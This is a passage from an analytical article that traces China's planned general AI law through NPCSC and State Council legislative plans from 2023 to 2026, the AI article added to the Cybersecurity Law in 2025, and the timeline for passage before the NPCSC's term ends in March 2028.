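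The State Council made the bigger change. In 2023 and 2024, it had named a draft AI law among the bills it was "preparing to submit". The annex to the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) lists 16 bills to submit and 25 in preparation, but no AI law. The plan mentions AI legislation only in a short sentence in its body, after the projects on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence"). By May 2025, neither plan named an AI law, and the State Council had adopted the vaguer phrase that the NPCSC had used since 2023.

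The new sentence didn't put AI in a tier or list a drafting agency. The only other subject the State Council treated this way that year was outbound investment. By 2026 outbound investment had its own entry with three drafting agencies, but as a regulation, which the State Council can issue without going to the NPCSC. "Legislation" (立法) in these plans covers both laws and regulations, so the 2025 sentence didn't commit the State Council to sending the NPCSC a bill on AI. The NPCSC's own plan, however, suggests that legislators expected to pass something.

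The State Council did not explain why it removed the title. It may have agreed with Zhou that a general law could wait, or the agencies may have disagreed about what such a law should contain. The removal may not be permanent, since the Pharmacists Law, which came directly after the AI law in the 2023 list, is absent from the 2025 list but back in the 2026 one.

### How a delegates' proposal became the legislature's

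On 17 June 2025, the official newspaper Legal Daily ran a front-page report headlined "Multiple NPC Representatives Propose Drafting an Artificial Intelligence Law", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Some foreign reports attributed the delegates' proposal to the legislature itself. Werner (2025), *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, credits it to the NPC as a whole in the headline and cites an NPC "press release". Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) attributes the motion to the NPC Standing Committee and lists its status as "under deliberation".

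Wei's account of delegate bills rules this out. "Motion" is a common translation of 议案, which Wei translates as "bill". Delegates introduce these bills in March, and Wei notes that the special committees report on them only at the end of the year. The legislature had therefore not taken a position on the proposal by June 2025, let alone made one of its own.

A translation problem probably made the mistake easier to make. Werner describes the AI law as a "preliminary review project" in the NPCSC's 2025 plan, a literal translation of 预备审议项目 that suggests a first review is coming. Wei translates the term as "backup project", which conveys that the NPCSC will probably not review the bill that year.

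The proposal's content also conflicted with what Zhou had said in the spring. According to Werner, the delegates wanted to sort AI into four levels of risk: practices to be banned, high-risk systems, systems that raise transparency concerns, and low-risk systems. This structure is very close to that of the EU's AI Act.

### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

The NPCSC did legislate on AI in 2025, by amending the Cybersecurity Law. It first reviewed the amendment in September. According to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), the drafters added the AI content only before the second review in October. The NPCSC passed the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025).

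The addition is a single article. Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, called it a provision of principle (原则性规定). It supports research on AI theory and algorithms, and calls for better infrastructure, ethical standards, risk monitoring and regulation. The article mainly sets out what the state should do, and the English version in HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) begins "The State supports".

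In an update to the June article, Werner described the amendment as a "strategic shift" away from a standalone AI law. He said it included a risk classification system, penalties for deepfakes and stronger prohibitions on social scoring, but none of these appears in Wang Xiang's summary of the AI article. The amendment is better seen as an example of the approach Wang Hongyu recommended in 2024, amending existing laws where that was enough. It could count as legislation on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" under the five-year plan, so the NPCSC could in theory have stopped there.

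It still treated the subject as open. The following March, NPCSC chairman Zhao Leji summarised the year's work for the full NPC. His *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) presented the cybersecurity amendment as a matter of legal accountability, data security and personal information, without mentioning AI. Later in the report, he promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". AI had been one of six sectors named in 2025 and was now the only one.

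### Wei's verdict and the plans of May 2026

Wei's most recent comment on the AI law dates from February 2026. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Wei, 2026), he said he would skip recurring proposals on which the latest committee reports gave "no meaningful updates", "including closely watched legislation like the Artificial Intelligence Law". A year earlier, the same type of report had revealed the lead ministry and the framework draft. Drafting may have continued since then without the committees having anything new they wanted to disclose, but the framework draft is still the most advanced stage anyone has reported.

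Officials continued to speak of research. On 12 March, the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would accelerate research on AI legislation and introduce regulations on airspace management that year, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The minister gave no such timeline for the AI law. Even the timeline for the airspace regulations was not firm, since two months later the State Council's plan listed them only as being in preparation.

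In late April, a spokesperson previewed the NPCSC's annual plan. The preview, which Wei translated in *2025 Recording & Review Report* (2026), names the bills for review, and none is an AI law. It mentions the backup projects only as a group, so it does not show whether they still included AI.

The NPC Standing Committee and the State Council both released their 2026 plans on 11 May. The AI phrase in the Standing Committee's plan has the same wording and position as in 2025. The subject next to it has become more specific, going from cyber governance in 2024 to unlawful conduct online in 2025 and online violence in 2026. The planners seem to have been working out what they wanted to legislate about the internet, but there is no sign that they did the same for AI.

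The NPCSC's 2025 and 2026 plans also show that titled projects advanced more often than untitled ones. Of the 22 backup projects listed by title in 2025, 11 had moved to the review lists a year later, but none of the three untitled subjects had. One untitled subject had advanced the year before. The comprehensive law on finance, a research item beside AI in 2024, became a titled bill for first review in 2025.

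Committee reports can signal such entries early. In February, Wei had reported that the agriculture committee would "actively push for" projects on agricultural protection and promotion in the 2026 plan. The NPCSC then added that subject to the plan, in the same sentence as AI.

The State Council's wording changed more. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the main clause as "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". The plan also calls for better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and other things AI depends on, and for rules on AI's main uses. But the AI law is not among the 14 bills to be submitted or the 28 in preparation. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short summary of both plans, does not mention AI.

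The State Council had already published the title of a general AI law in June 2023 and again in 2024, so the May 2026 plan, which contains no title, is not the first official confirmation that China plans such a law. *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), by the law firm Advant Nctm, describes the references to accelerating comprehensive AI legislation as new. The word "comprehensive" is new, but the State Council had already planned to advance AI legislation in 2025. The firm also attributes the wording to the NPCSC, whose own plan had not changed.

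The word "comprehensive" broadens the scope. A few narrow amendments, or even the single article in the Cybersecurity Law, would have fit the 2025 wording but not the 2026 wording. In scope, the State Council moved back towards the general law of 2023. However, it did not put the law back on a list of bills, and "comprehensive legislation" could still mean several laws and regulations instead of one statute.

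On 27 May, two weeks after the plan came out, the Ministry of Justice, which drafts the plan, spoke more cautiously about the legislation. Vice Minister Wu Zeng promised at a press conference to speed up "studying and advancing" (研究推进) comprehensive AI legislation, CCTV News reported. The added word "studying" suggests that the government had not yet settled the law's content.

### Where things stood in late 2026

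On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, held a press conference on the country's new five-year economic plan. Caixin's report on the event said that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI (基础性综合性立法). The word "foundational" comes closer to describing a general statute, because it suggests a law on which more specific rules would rest. But the NDRC was not the lead drafter that the NPC committee had named for 2024, and announcing legislation at a press conference does not add a bill to a legislative plan. Caixin also reported that China still had no unified national law on AI.

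The government does not appear to have published a draft or submitted one to the NPCSC by early December 2026. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also notes that there is no official draft, only proposals by academics. Wei does not appear to have written about the AI law since February, and his May newsletter on the year's agenda did not discuss it. His site remained active, publishing a detailed preview of the NPCSC's June session.

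| Date | Issuer | Wording on AI | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 March 2025 | NPCSC work report | "Intensify research" on legislation in AI and five other sectors | None; separate from the 34 bills |
| May 2025 | NPCSC annual plan | "Healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Research item |
| May 2025 | State Council annual plan | "Advance legislative work" on the healthy development of AI | None; body of the plan only |
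| 9 March 2026 | NPCSC work report | "Strengthen legislative research" in AI and other sectors | None; separate from the named bills |
| 12 March 2026 | Minister of justice | Accelerate research on AI legislation | None; public statement |
| 11 May 2026 | NPCSC annual plan | Same as in 2025 | Research item |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council annual plan | Accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI | None; body of the plan only |
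| 27 May 2026 | Vice minister of justice | Speed up "studying and advancing" comprehensive legislation | None; public statement |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation | None; public statement |

### The time left before March 2028

If the NPCSC keeps to its usual schedule, it has eight sessions left before the term ends: one in December 2026, six in 2027 and one in February 2028. A new law on a subject this broad would normally need three reviews. The table shows the latest possible first review, counted back from February 2028. Its first three rows are based on how quickly bills with three reviews moved in the previous term.

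| Pace from first review to passage | Latest first review |
| --- | --- |
| Slow but typical: 14 months | December 2026 |
| Average: 10 months | April 2027 |
| Fast but typical: 6 months | August 2027 |
| Three reviews at consecutive sessions | October 2027 |
| Two reviews at consecutive sessions | December 2027 |

At the average pace, the State Council would have to finish and submit the bill by about April 2027. The time from submission to passage can be longer than the time from first review to passage. The State Council submitted the Law on National Development Plans on 10 February 2025, and the full NPC passed it 13 months later, in March 2026, after three reviews by the NPCSC. On that timetable, the State Council would have to submit an AI bill in January 2027.

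The finance law is probably the best guide to the earlier stages, since it too was a research item in May 2024. It became a titled bill in May 2025, and Advant Nctm dates its public draft to March 2026. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) lists it first among the topics for the June session, about 13 months after it got a title in the plan. If the AI law got a title in May 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would reach the NPCSC in June 2028, after the term had ended.

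The NPCSC can move much faster when it wants to. The cybersecurity amendment took it less than two months. The law against cross-border corruption was not in its 2025 plan, but came up for first review in 2026 and passed by November of that year. However, the amendment was a narrow change to an existing law, and the corruption law had a much narrower subject than AI.

Review times are hard to predict, even for Wei. In his March 2025 newsletter, he wrote that five bills that had already been reviewed twice would "most certainly pass in 2025". Four did, but the Financial Stability Law was still pending in 2026. In the same issue, he thought 2027 was a more realistic date than 2026 for passing the environmental code, but the NPC passed it in March 2026.

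The AI law could therefore still pass before March 2028, but only if the State Council submits a bill within months or the NPCSC hurries it through. A bill submitted as late as the beginning of 2028 could still get a first review before the term ends, and NPC Observer counts a first review as completing a project in the five-year plan.
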